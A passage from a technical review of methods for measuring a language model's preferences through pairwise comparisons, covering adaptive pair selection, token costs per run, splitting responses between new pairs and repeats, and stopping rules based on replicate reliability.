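| Gaussian process | Utility as a function of features | About n³ | Any number, with provisional updates |

### Two rules on the same four tasks

Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, propose choosing the pair that is most likely to be in the wrong order. If the errors are normal, that probability is

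P(wrong order) = Φ(−|μx − μy| / √V)

An example shows how this differs from D-optimal design. Suppose a Bradley–Terry fit gives a poem a utility of 1.0, a program 0.8, a letter 0 and spam −2.0. The poem and the program appear in many comparisons, so each has an error variance of 0.05. The letter and the spam appear in few, so each has a variance of 0.6, and all the errors are independent.

| Pair | Gap | V | Chance of wrong order | D-optimal gain |
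|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem–program | 0.2 | 0.10 | **26%** | 0.024 |
| Program–letter | 0.8 | 0.65 | 16% | **0.130** |
| Poem–letter | 1.0 | 0.65 | 11% | 0.120 |
| Letter–spam | 2.0 | 1.20 | 3% | 0.119 |
| Program–spam | 2.8 | 0.65 | 0.03% | 0.035 |
| Poem–spam | 3.0 | 0.65 | 0.01% | 0.029 |

The wrong-order rule picks poem–program, the only pair whose order is seriously in doubt. D-optimal design ranks that pair last, because both utilities are already well measured, and picks program–letter. Suppose each rule's chosen pair now gets 20 responses that match the predictions, so the utility estimates do not change. D-optimal design then picks letter–spam, because the spam is now the least well-measured item. Under the wrong-order rule, the chance that the poem and the program are in the wrong order falls only to 22%, still the highest of any pair. If repeats are allowed, the rule keeps picking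 this pair for about 60 responses.

If the model is indifferent between two options, no number of responses will settle their order. Maystre and Grossglauser observed this problem with real data on 100 kinds of sushi, where smallest-gap selection got worse as the number of comparisons grew because it kept choosing the same few hard pairs. The standard algorithm avoids this problem by never repeating a pair.

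Fathullah and Gales used language models to judge summaries and stories, and report that their rules, especially the wrong-order rule, cut the number of comparisons by about half. Their stated baseline maximises p(1 − p) · V, so it ranks pairs in the same order as D-optimal design. They scored each method by how well its ranking matched human ratings, which suits a rule that targets order, so the result does not show that the wrong-order rule would measure distances better.

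### What the theorems say

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that adaptivity can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed under strong assumptions. They assume that each item has a known position in d-dimensional space, that the chooser always prefers the item closer to some ideal point, and that every answer is consistent. Each answer then shows which side of the boundary between two items the ideal point is on. Their algorithm adds items in random order and asks only about pairs whose result does not already follow from earlier answers. As the region that could contain the ideal point shrinks, fewer new boundaries cross it. Once k items are in order, the chance that a given comparison with the next item is still needed is on the order of 1/k². The number of comparisons needed to rank n items is therefore proportional to d log n on average,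 while random selection needs almost all the pairs.

Random selection does badly here because the exact order depends on a few decisive pairs, and a random sample usually misses some of them. A similar problem arises without known positions. If answers are always consistent, only a direct comparison can determine the order of two neighbours in the ranking, and a random sample of 9,000 pairs from 500 items would include only about 36 of the 499 neighbouring pairs. This argument is weaker for a language model, because its answers come as frequencies. If x beats z 90% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time, a fit can place x above y even if the two were never compared.

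Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, allow noisy answers and do not need known positions. They give each item a score τ, the probability that it beats a randomly chosen other item. Their algorithm compares each undecided item with random opponents and drops the item once a confidence interval shows which group it belongs to. Let τ(k) be the score of the item ranked k. To separate the top k items from the rest, an adaptive method needs roughly this many comparisons, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

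Sum over the top k of 1/(τ(i) − τ(k+1))² + sum over the rest of 1/(τ(k) − τ(i))²

A method that fixes its pairs in advance needs about n log n / (τ(k) − τ(k+1))² comparisons, because it compares every item as often as the hardest borderline case requires. The adaptive method quickly drops items far from the border, which can reduce the number of comparisons by as much as a factor of n if scores are evenly spaced. If all the top items have one score and all the others have another, every item is equally hard to place, and the adaptive method needs almost as many comparisons as the fixed one.

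The gain can also disappear when the aim is a full ranking, which is closer to what a preference study needs. A full ranking requires telling each item apart from its neighbours. By the same theorem, when scores are evenly spaced, every item is about equally hard to place, so adaptivity saves at most logarithmic factors. It helps more when some items have close scores and others are well separated.

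Heckel and colleagues also ask whether assuming a Thurstonian or Bradley–Terry model helps with ranking. If all win probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1, knowing the correct model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. If choices are almost deterministic, the reduction can be large, because sorting can find the top item with about n log n comparisons, while their algorithm needs about n² log n. GPT-4o's average win rate of about 90% puts it closer to the second case. But assuming a model can also lead to errors when the data don't fit it. In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the Bradley–Terry win probabilities with random numbers. Two algorithms that relied on the model's structure then often named the wrong top item, while theirs remained accurate. Preference studies face this risk too, since Chawla and colleagues found that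 language models do depart from a single scale. The theorem concerns only order, so a researcher who wants distances has to assume a model that defines them.

### What the experiments show

In simulations, adaptive selection generally does better than random selection, but not every adaptive rule does. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared methods on 100 simulated items with about 550 pairs each. Only full Swiss tournaments, especially a version that used information gain, consistently beat a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs. Elo ratings, also computed from random pairs, did worse than the Bradley–Terry fit.

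*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) tested six selection rules on 50 matched sets of simulated data. Choosing the pair with the highest entropy worked best at low and moderate noise, where it clearly beat random selection. It was no longer the best rule at the highest noise levels, perhaps because it kept choosing pairs that were uncertain only because the answers were unreliable. A more elaborate version that looked one step ahead performed worst of the six. The low-noise results are encouraging for language models that answer decisively, but less so for items on which a model's answers are erratic.

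Experiments in which a language model chooses between items mostly use other baselines. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) had Google's Flan-T5-XL judge which of two documents better matched a search query, to find the best 10 of 100. They scored the results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list. With 300 calls to the model, an adaptive algorithm that concentrates on likely top items scored 66.1, while the best sorting method scored 56.4. With 100 or 150 calls, the adaptive algorithm was still in its warm-up phase and scored only 30.1, against 55.9 for Quicksort. With 500 calls, another sorting method scored slightly higher than the adaptive algorithm.

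Results on a wider range of search tasks were also mixed. The adaptive algorithm, which presented each pair in one randomly chosen order, matched Quicksort's average score of 56.8 with about a seventh of the calls. Bubble sort scored 60.4 but used four times as many calls as the adaptive algorithm. These scores cover only the top ten documents, so they are weak evidence of how accurately these algorithms would place the other 90.

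*PsychePass* (2026) used language-model judges to compare how well other models conduct therapy conversations. Four Swiss rounds gave rankings close to those from a full set of comparisons, at about twice the efficiency. Random pairs might also have given similar rankings, since many comparisons in a full set add little information.

None of the experiments with language-model judges measures savings against random pairs or tests selection rules on a model's own preferences. Studies of those preferences, including one by Mazeika and colleagues, use adaptive selection without showing how much it helps. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* collected 12,500 adaptive comparisons among 500 items, in five rounds with five partners per item, but that design alone does not show how well random partners would have done. A saving of about half, as in the experiment with animated images, is plausible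 for a large set, but nobody appears to have measured it.

Such a test would need no new answers from a model, because Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair in their sets of 50 items, in both orders. A researcher could replay any selection rule on that data, using only the answers for the pairs it selects, and compare the resulting utilities with a fit to the full data. Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested ASAP this way on complete sets of human judgements about images and videos. A test on 50 items could not show how the rules behave at 6,000, but it would give the first direct estimate of how many comparisons adaptivity saves in measuring a model's own preferences.

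## What a run costs

Saving comparisons matters more when each one costs more, and studies count that cost in different units. A pair is two items the researcher chooses to compare. A response is one answer to one prompt, and a single pair may take many responses. Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. Anyone who runs an open-weight model pays for time on graphics processors (GPUs) instead.

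For a model priced by the token, the cost of a run is

cost = pairs × orders × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the repeats are the responses collected in each order.

Confusing pairs, questions and responses can throw an estimate off by a factor of ten or more. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, using 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. Their default budget for 373 outcomes is 6,373 pairs, half the number of questions, so they probably asked about each pair in both orders. Six simulated citizens voted on every question, giving 76,476 responses.

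### The default budget

The standard algorithm's budget is 2N log₂ N pairs for N items, so each item is compared with 4 log₂ N others on average. Doubling the number of items raises that average by only four, while the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples.

| Items | All pairs | Default budget | Share of all pairs | Partners per item | Sorting minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,328 | 27% | 27 | 525 |
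| 500 | 124,750 | 8,965 | 7% | 36 | 3,768 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19,931 | 4% | 40 | 8,530 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 265,754 | 0.5% | 53 | 118,459 |

(The budgets are rounded down.)

The formula saves little for small sets. With 17 items or fewer, it gives more pairs than exist, and with 50 items it still gives 46% of all possible pairs. For sets this small, a researcher may as well ask about every pair, as Chawla and colleagues did.

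The last column shows the fewest comparisons that could guarantee a complete ranking if every answer were consistent. Five items have 120 possible orders, and each answer can at best halve the number that remain possible. Six answers can distinguish at most 64 orders and seven at most 128, so five items need at least seven comparisons. In general, N items have N! orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1) and need at least log₂(N!) comparisons.

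The default budget for 500 items is about 2.4 times the sorting minimum, which assumes one answer per pair. The main runs of Mazeika and colleagues collect 20 answers per pair, so a run of this size takes about 48 times the minimum number of answers. The extra answers average out noise and measure the distances between items, which a perfect sort would not reveal. A useful fit also doesn't require a complete ranking. Swapping two neighbours among 10,000 items hardly affects a correlation with the true utilities, so a study that needs only approximate positions can use fewer answers than the sorting minimum.

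### Pricing 500 outcomes

The main experiments of Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 pairs, with ten responses to each pair in each order, for a total of 179,300 responses from one model. If all 23 models had the same budget, the total was about 4.1 million responses.

Their prompt is roughly 80 tokens long with two brief outcomes, and the answer is one letter. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the estimates here use round figures of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A run then costs about $30: $28.70 for 14.3 million input tokens and $1.80 for 0.18 million output tokens. Each of these two costs is proportional to its own token price.

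Asking about all 124,750 pairs in the same way would cost about $420. That is affordable for one model, but not for dozens of models or repeated runs. With 10,000 outcomes, a run with the default budget would cost about $900, and comparing every pair would cost about $170,000.

At these prices, adaptive selection can save little on a small job. If it halves the number of pairs needed, as Mergesort did in the experiment with animated images, an equally accurate random design would cost $60 instead of $30 for 500 short outcomes. The random design would need only one fit, and all the questions could be sent at once. For a single cheap run, a researcher could reasonably pay the extra $30 to avoid the complications of adaptive selection.

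Longer prompts and answers change the picture. The table below keeps the same 179,300 responses and the same prices.

| What the model reads and writes | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short outcomes, one letter | 80 | 1 | $30 |
| Two tasks, only the label of the chosen task | 300 | 3 | $113 |
| Two tasks, then 300 tokens of work on one | 300 | 300 | $645 |
| Two short outcomes, 500 tokens of reasoning, one letter | 80 | 501 | $927 |
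| A 5,000-token document, two short outcomes, one letter | 5,080 | 1 | $1,823 |

The last row resembles a robustness check by Mazeika and colleagues, who placed their questions after long software-engineering logs to see whether the utilities would drift. The token counts are assumptions, and real tasks vary widely in length. A few user requests in a set may run to thousands of tokens, and each raises the cost of every pair it appears in, so the average length matters more than the typical length.

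For an open-weight model, the running time is the total number of tokens divided by the number the hardware processes per second. At an illustrative 5,000 tokens per second, reading 14.3 million input tokens takes about 48 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues used A100 GPUs for their open-weight models, and Gilg and colleagues rented A100s and H100s, but neither paper gives the hours used or the cost.

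### What published studies spent

The Gemma post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports about 15 comparisons per task over 10,000 tasks. If each task appeared in about 15 pairs, the run had about 75,000 pairs, or 28% of the default budget for a set that size. If the number of pairs was instead 15 times the number of tasks, the total was about 150,000. The first reading is more natural because the selection rule uses the number of comparisons each task has had.

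The number of responses per pair is also uncertain. In the later paper, Gilg and colleagues showed each pair in one randomly chosen order, so the number of orders in the cost formula is one, but they do not state how often they repeated the question. With a single response per pair, the 75,000 answers in the post's run would be fewer than the 118,459 needed to sort 10,000 tasks even without noise. The fit could not then have ranked every task exactly, but a probe does not need an exact ranking.

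Besides the original run on the main task set, the post describes three replications with new seeds, whose utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original, and a separate run on 4,000 new tasks to test the probe. If all of these runs used 15 comparisons per task, they took about 330,000 pairs in total. That is about a quarter more than the 265,754 pairs that a single run on the main set would have taken at the default budget.

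The post also describes repeating the procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, with "10,000 pairwise comparisons via active learning". This figure is hard to reconcile with a set of 10,000 tasks, because each task would have had only two partners on average. The standard algorithm uses that many for its random starting graph, so no comparisons would have remained for active learning.

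The probe's accuracy is also evidence against that reading. With two opponents, a task can win zero, one or two comparisons. Even if the model always chose the task it ranked higher, the number of wins would correlate at only about 0.71 with the task's true rank. A fit can do somewhat better by accounting for the opponents' strength, but the probe reached a correlation of 0.915 with the fitted utilities, which would be surprising if those utilities were mostly noise. Either the run covered fewer tasks or "comparisons" is a mistake for "tasks". 10,000 pairs are enough for about 1,300 tasks at 15 comparisons per task, or about 550 at the default budget.

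| Study | Items | Pairs | Responses per pair | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, main runs | 500 | 8,965 | 20 | 179,300 per model |
| Mazeika and colleagues, simulated assembly | 373 | 6,373 (inferred) | 12 (inferred) | 76,476 |
| Gemma post, main run | 10,000 | about 75,000 (inferred) | Not stated | 75,000 or more |
| Gilg and colleagues, full grid | 100 | 4,950 | 10 | 49,500 |

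The full grid in the last row comes from an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues copied internal states from one prompt to another and needed the model's ordinary choices as a baseline. They asked about every pair of 100 tasks, five times in each order. This took less than twice as many responses as the default budget with 20 responses per pair, which would have taken about 26,600.

### Repeating a pair or asking a new one

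If the model's true probability of choosing x over y is p, the share of n responses that favour x has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 responses, this is 0.11 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.9, so 20 responses are too few to reliably distinguish a model that is indifferent between x and y from one that chooses x 60% of the time. Halving the error would take 80 responses.

The utilities are much more accurate than the result from any single pair, because each draws on about 36 pairs. The researcher therefore has to decide how to divide a fixed number of responses between new pairs and repeats. If one scale described the model's choices perfectly, the division would not matter, because a response to an evenly matched pair would carry the same information whether the pair was new or repeated.

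The choices of real models depart from a single scale, though, and repeats cannot average out these departures. Suppose that the true gap for each pair differs from the gap between the two utilities by a random amount with standard deviation τ, in the standardised units used earlier. Let s² be the sampling variance of the gap from one response, about 1.57 for an evenly matched pair. If an item has m partners whose utilities are known, and n responses to each pair, the variance of the error in its utility is

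(τ² + s²/n) / m

More repeats shrink only the second term in the bracket, while more partners shrink both. The next table shows four ways to divide 720 responses per item, the number in the main runs of Mazeika and colleagues. In its last column, τ is 0.3, so a pair with equal utilities might have a true split of 62 to 38.

| Partners per item | Responses per pair | Standard error if one scale fits exactly | Standard error if τ = 0.3 |
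|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| 36 | 20 | 0.047 | 0.068 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.059 |
| 360 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

The last row is too optimistic, because no item in a set of 500 has 360 close neighbours. Many of the extra pairs would have wide gaps and give little information. But going from 36 partners to 72 should be a real improvement if every response costs the same.

Often they do not cost the same. Once the model has read a prompt, drawing another answer from it can cost very little. Let c₀ be the cost of reading a pair in both orders and c₁ the cost of one more answer. For a fixed amount of money, the error is smallest when

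n = (s/τ) · √(c₀/c₁)

At the prices used above, reading 80 tokens twice costs 32 times as much as writing one letter. The best number of responses per pair is then about 24 if τ = 0.3 and about 12 if τ = 0.6. So the 20 responses that Mazeika and colleagues collect are sensible if the researcher pays for each prompt once, but wasteful if they pay for it again with every response. These values of τ are assumed. A researcher could estimate τ by collecting many responses on a few dozen pairs and checking how far their win rates are from the fitted probabilities.

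Mazeika and colleagues found that going beyond 20 responses barely changes the utilities, but another of their tests seems to conflict with this. In that test, they varied both the number of responses and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The fitted means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o's were more sensitive to the number of responses. The two results are compatible if most of that sensitivity appears below ten responses per order. The effect may also be small, since "more sensitive" is relative to a correlation above 0.99.

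The temperature result favours comparing new pairs over repeating old ones. Changing the temperature changes how lopsided the win rates are, but the fitted means kept almost the same pattern. This suggests that the utilities depend more on which items win against which opponents than on the exact win rates. At a temperature of zero, repeating a prompt should give the same answer nearly every time, so one response in each order is enough.

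Repeats do have one advantage, which is that they show directly how close a pair is. A split of 11 to 9 indicates a close pair, whereas with single answers closeness must be estimated from the items' other comparisons. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-Sample* points out that many methods ignore how noise varies between pairs, although noise indicates how similar two items are.

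### Ways to spend less

For one-letter answers, reading the model's token probabilities saves the most, because one pass over the prompt replaces ten sampled answers. The run on 500 outcomes takes 17,930 prompts instead of 179,300 and costs about $3. Using probabilities also keeps the fitted gaps finite when one item in a pair would have won all 20 responses.

This method requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services restrict. It also works poorly for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of "A" then depends on the reasoning, and the researcher still has to sample several lines of reasoning and average over them.

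Where probabilities are unavailable, some services return several answers to one prompt and charge for the input only once. Getting ten answers per prompt would cut the cost of the $30 run to less than $5. Caching also saves money. The software stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for other prompts that begin the same way. This helps most when prompts share a long text, as with the software-engineering logs. The shared text has to come before the two options, because the stored work can be reused only up to the point where two prompts differ.

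When the model must do the task it picks, the easiest way to reduce the cost is to shorten its output. The model writes its choice before it starts the task, so stopping it after "Task A:" does not change the choice. Wang and colleagues stopped after 300 tokens. Stopping at the label instead reduces the cost in the pricing table above from $645 to $113. But the researcher then cannot see whether the model would have done the task or refused.

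Some providers also discount requests that can wait. Adaptive selection is poorly suited to this because each batch depends on the answers to the previous one. The standard algorithm needs 18 rounds for 500 items, including the starting graph. If each round took a day, the run would take 18 days, while a random design would take one.

### Costs outside the formula

The algorithm itself takes little computation for 500 items but much more for 10,000. At that size, it must calculate nearly 50 million gaps and as many degree sums for the two filters before each batch. The gaps alone take about 400 megabytes if the program stores each as an eight-byte number. With the default batch of 500 pairs, the algorithm repeats these calculations 531 times and refits 20,000 parameters each time. At one batch a day, the run would take almost a year and a half.

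Most of that work is unnecessary. A batch of 500 pairs involves at most 1,000 of the 10,000 items, so most utilities change little between one fit and the next. Raising the batch size to 10,000 gives one pair per item, the same ratio as the default batch with 500 items, and reduces the number of batches to 26. The program can also score a random sample of candidate pairs. If the two filters act independently, a sample of one million leaves about 20,000 pairs, enough to fill the larger batch twice.

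Some of the responses a researcher pays for will contain no usable choice. In the GPT-OSS-120B run, the model refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests. Getting 20 usable answers at that rate takes about 31 attempts. If the model answers in free text, a second model may have to extract the choice from each answer, which adds a charge per response. Gilg and colleagues also paid for commercial models to sort their tasks into topics and to judge outputs.

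Testing the fit on 1,000 random held-out pairs, with 20 responses each, adds 20,000 responses to the 179,300, or about 11%. A full replicate run doubles the number of responses. Each new wording, language or persona (a character that the prompt tells the model to play) also needs its own measurement. To limit this extra measurement, Gilg and colleagues screened 16 conditions on 500 tasks, then measured the selected ones on all 6,000.

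Published budgets also leave out exploratory work. Gilg and colleagues state that theirs used more computing than the experiments they report. Someone planning a similar project should therefore expect to need at least twice the computing of the reported experiments, unless they already have a tested prompt and set of items.

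## When to stop: telling whether utilities have stabilised

The standard algorithm of Mazeika and colleagues stops when it has used its budget of comparisons, whether or not the utilities have stabilised. A fixed budget is easy to plan and is the same for every model. But the number of comparisons needed depends on how decisively the model chooses and how much the items differ, and the researcher knows neither in advance.

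To decide when to stop, researchers can check how closely successive fits or replicate runs agree, how well the fit predicts held-out pairs, how large the standard errors are, or whether the final analysis is still changing. Each measure can look satisfactory while the utilities are still inaccurate.

### Order, distances and the top group

Some studies need only the order of the items, some need the distances between them, and some need only the top items. These stabilise at different rates. The table below shows how closely two independent runs would agree if the true utilities and the errors were both normally distributed.

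| Correlation between runs | Pairs that both runs put in the same order | Overlap of the top 10% | Overlap of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 56% | 38% |
| 0.94 | 89% | 76% | 64% |
| 0.97 | 92% | 83% | 74% |
| 0.98 | 94% | 86% | 79% |

At a correlation of 0.94, the two runs still rank one pair in nine in opposite orders. If one run is used to list a model's 100 favourite tasks out of 10,000, a second run would replace more than a third of them. The average utility of a topic is much more stable, because the errors of hundreds of tasks largely cancel out.

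Distances need a separate check because the correlation would still be 1 if every gap doubled between one fit and the next. Gaps can grow in practice, since items that never lose move outwards as their wins accumulate. One solution is to compare the two fits' predicted win probabilities for the same pairs, because probabilities have a fixed scale. Individual gaps are also noisier than the correlation suggests. At a correlation of 0.94, the error in the gap between two items has a standard deviation of about 0.35 times the spread of all the measured utilities, so a single gap smaller than about 0.7 times the spread could be noise.

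### Agreement between successive fits

The cheapest test is to correlate the utilities after each batch with those from the batch before:

r = corr(μ̂ after batch t, μ̂ after batch t − 1)

The researcher stops when r passes a threshold such as 0.99. But the two fits share nearly all their data, so they also share most of their errors.

If the error variance of each utility is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, the expected correlation between an earlier fit and a later one is √(R/R′), where R and R′ are their reliabilities. For a model that answers at random, both reliabilities are zero, and the expected correlation is √(m/m′), where m and m′ are the average numbers of comparisons per item before and after the batch. In a run on 500 items, the last batch raises this average from 34 to 36, so the expected correlation for such a model is about 0.97.

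| Reliability before the last batch | Correlation between independent runs | Correlation between the last two fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random answers) | 0 | 0.972 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.986 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.994 |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.998 |

A researcher who stopped once the last two fits correlated at 0.97 would therefore accept utilities fitted to random answers. Smaller batches make the test even weaker, since with 50 pairs per batch instead of 500, the last two fits to random answers would correlate at 0.997. Comparing the final fit with the fit at half the data is more informative, because random answers would give a correlation of only 0.71.

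In a related check, Gilg and colleagues refitted Gemma's utilities five times, each time leaving out one of the five source collections and every comparison involving its tasks. The new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.931 to 0.990. A high correlation was to be expected because every comparison in a refit was also in the original fit.

Some of these correlations are lower than noise alone would explain. Leaving out WildChat, Alpaca or MATH removed about a quarter of the tasks, and so perhaps a quarter of each remaining task's opponents. If the original reliability was about 0.94, losing that much data at random should give a correlation of about 0.99, but these three refits gave 0.931 to 0.945. The missing tasks may have linked groups that now have few connections between them. Or the model's choices may not fit a single scale, so that a task's utility depends on its opponents.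 In either case, utilities that are stable for one set of items can shift when the set changes.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Held-out accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model more often chose the item with the higher fitted utility. The researcher can stop when accuracy passes a threshold, or when it stops rising. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used 0.85 as a sanity threshold. Accuracy across its 28 fits ranged from 0.889 to 1.000, with a mean of 0.944.

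Unlike agreement between successive fits, this test would detect a model that answers at random, because accuracy would be about 50%. But once the fit is reasonably good, accuracy rises only slightly as the fit improves. If a model always chose the item with the higher true utility, and the utilities followed a normal curve, a reliability of 0.80 would give an accuracy of about 85%, 0.94 would give 92%, and 0.98 would give 95.5%. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error at 92% is almost a percentage point. The accuracy curve can therefore look flat while the order of similar items is still improving.

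The test pairs have to be random, as they were for Mazeika and colleagues, because active learning picks pairs with similar utilities, which are the hardest to predict. If two items' true utilities differ by a tenth of the overall spread, a fit with a reliability of 0.94 would order them correctly only about 61% of the time, even though it orders 92% of random pairs correctly. A researcher who tests the fit on each new batch before adding that batch to the data may even see accuracy fall over the run, because the algorithm gets better at finding close pairs.

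Checking too often causes a different error. Suppose true accuracy is stuck at 83% and the researcher tests it on 200 fresh random pairs after each of 17 batches, intending to stop at 85%. Each test has about a 26% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. The researcher would then report an accuracy of at least 85% for a fit whose true accuracy is 83%. Using a fixed test set reduces the number of independent chances, but the researcher still stops when the measured accuracy happens to be high. The remedy is to set some pairs aside and test on them only once, after the run has ended.

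### Agreement between replicate runs

Two runs on the same items with different seeds and fresh responses do not share sampling errors. Their correlation therefore estimates reliability directly:

R = corr(μ̂ from run 1, μ̂ from run 2)

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the best published figure for how repeatable a language model's task utilities are. With about 15 comparisons per task, the utilities from three replicate runs on Gemma correlated with the original ones at 0.94. The post gives only this one figure for all three runs, without a range. If each run covered all 10,000 tasks, chance variation in the tasks would change the figure by only about 0.001. A correlation of 0.94 implies that about 94% of the variation in the measured utilities is repeatable and 6% is noise. Utilities from a single run would then correlate with noise-free utilities at √0.94,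 or about 0.97, which is higher because only one of the two sets contains noise.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with more data. Let T be the variance of the repeatable part of the utilities and E the variance of the noise. Reliability is T/(T + E). With k times as much data, the noise falls to E/k, so the new reliability is T/(T + E/k). Written in terms of the original reliability R, this becomes

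R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For the Gemma run, T is 0.94 and E is 0.06 if the total variance is 1. Doubling the data cuts the noise to 0.03, and the predicted reliability is 0.94/0.97, or about 0.97. Solving the formula for k gives the data needed to reach a target reliability R*:

k = R*(1 − R) / (R(1 − R*))

A target of 0.98 gives k = (0.98 × 0.06)/(0.94 × 0.02), or about 3.1.

| Comparisons per task | Data relative to the Gemma run | Reliability |
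|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.84 (predicted) |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.91 (predicted) |
| 15 | 1 | 0.94 (measured) |
| 30 | 2 | 0.97 (predicted) |
| 47 | 3.1 | 0.98 (predicted) |
| 95 | 6.3 | 0.99 (predicted) |

The last few hundredths of reliability take many more comparisons, but the project had already collected enough data to gain most of them. A fit to the original run and all three replicates together would have a predicted reliability of 0.984.

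These predictions assume that errors in different runs are independent, that the additional comparisons are as informative as the earlier ones, and that they use new pairs. Repeating old pairs leaves some of the error in place, according to the earlier formula for dividing responses between partners and repeats. With active learning, later comparisons could be more informative because the fit has improved, or less informative because an item runs out of close opponents.

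The formula is especially inaccurate when there is very little data. For two comparisons per task, it predicts a reliability of 0.68, but the correlation of 0.71 calculated earlier for two random opponents corresponds to a reliability of about 0.50.

A high correlation between replicate runs shows only that the measurement is repeatable. It can come from any pattern that both runs repeat, including stable habits that are not preferences.

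Reliability also depends on how much the items' true utilities vary. Suppose half the tasks are harmful requests, all with a true utility of −1, and the other half are mathematics problems, all with a true utility of +1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, two runs will correlate at 0.94 even though the order of tasks within each group is only noise. The Gemma tasks are less extreme, but they include mathematics, which the model strongly prefers, and harmful requests, which it strongly avoids. If the variance of true utilities within one topic were a quarter of that in the whole set, with the same noise, the reliability within that topic would be only about 0.80. Researchers comparing tasks within a topic should calculate the replicate correlation for that topic alone.

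A check that Gilg and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests that higher reliability is possible. They measured 200 tasks with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and found that the utilities correlated at 0.975 with those from the run without it. Noise in either run and any real effect of the instruction would both lower this correlation, so the average reliability of the two runs on these tasks was at least about 0.975 if their errors were independent. The paper does not state how many comparisons each task had in this check, so the result cannot be added to the table as a second point.

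### How fast other measurements converge

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Gilg and colleagues appear to report how their utilities changed from batch to batch. Two recent papers on related measurements suggest that no single stopping point will suit every model or purpose.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models for probability distributions, including one over the destinations of travellers from a given US airport, and repeated the request to see when the answers stabilised. For one airport, the distribution was stable by the third sample for a model with 70 billion parameters, the fourth for one with 405 billion, and the 17th for one with 8 billion. The most likely answers settled first, while rare ones kept appearing. The 70-billion-parameter model gave 19 destinations some probability in its first sample and 32 over 20 samples. These were not pairwise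 choices, so the counts do not carry over to utilities, but the differences between models are a reason to test convergence separately for each one.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) separates the consistency of a model's comparisons from the variation between runs. It had three models compare cases in datasets on homelessness and measured consistency by how rarely sets of three cases formed cycles. This measure does not depend on the number of comparisons collected, whereas variation between runs depends partly on that number and on the method that turns comparisons into a ranking. A low rate of cycles is therefore not a reason to stop, because the researcher may still have too few comparisons to determine a consistent model's ranking.

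The same paper also found a departure from the Bradley–Terry model. If items are evenly spaced on a Bradley–Terry scale, cycles should become rarer as items are added, because most sets of three then contain items that are far apart. In the homelessness data, the cycle rate stayed roughly constant, so some of the inconsistent answers must have involved items that a single scale would place far apart. A stopping rule based on the assumption that only close pairs are uncertain would miss these errors.

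### Standard errors and the lesson from educational assessment

A researcher could also use the fit's own error estimates, stopping when the largest or average standard error of the utilities falls below a chosen value. The standard error of an item's utility is √Σii, the square root of its error variance. A Bayesian method can use the width of each item's 95% credible interval in the same way. If the distribution is normal, that width is about 3.9 standard errors.

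Standard errors help find badly measured items. Gilg and colleagues used the fitted σ for a similar purpose when they listed each persona's favourite and least favourite tasks. They left out every task whose σ was above that persona's median, to avoid tasks that were extreme only because of noise. A stopping rule has to use the standard error instead of the σ of a Thurstonian fit, because σ reflects how erratic the model's choices are, and more data does not reduce that.

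The usual formulas for standard errors assume that the utility model is correct and that the researcher fixed the pairs in advance. If the choices do not fit a single scale, the standard errors are too small. Active learning breaks the second assumption, and education researchers have studied the consequences in detail.

In comparative judgement, examiners look at two students' essays at a time and pick the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit, which this field usually calls a Rasch model, then gives each essay a score. The standard measure of quality is scale separation reliability:

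SSR = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores)

If the standard errors are right, SSR needs only one run to estimate the same share of true variation as the correlation between replicate runs. Adaptive versions of the method pair essays with similar scores, much like the gap filter. They seemed to work very well, and *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt) presented the method as an alternative to marking. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive selection can substantially inflate SSR, giving values above 0.8 even from random data.

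Suppose all the essays are equally good and every judgement is a coin flip. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, so the algorithm pairs them with other lucky winners. When one of them wins again, the result counts as a win over a strong opponent, and its fitted score rises further. Lucky winners rarely meet unlucky losers again, so few later results can correct the gap between their scores. The variance of the scores grows, and SSR rises with it.

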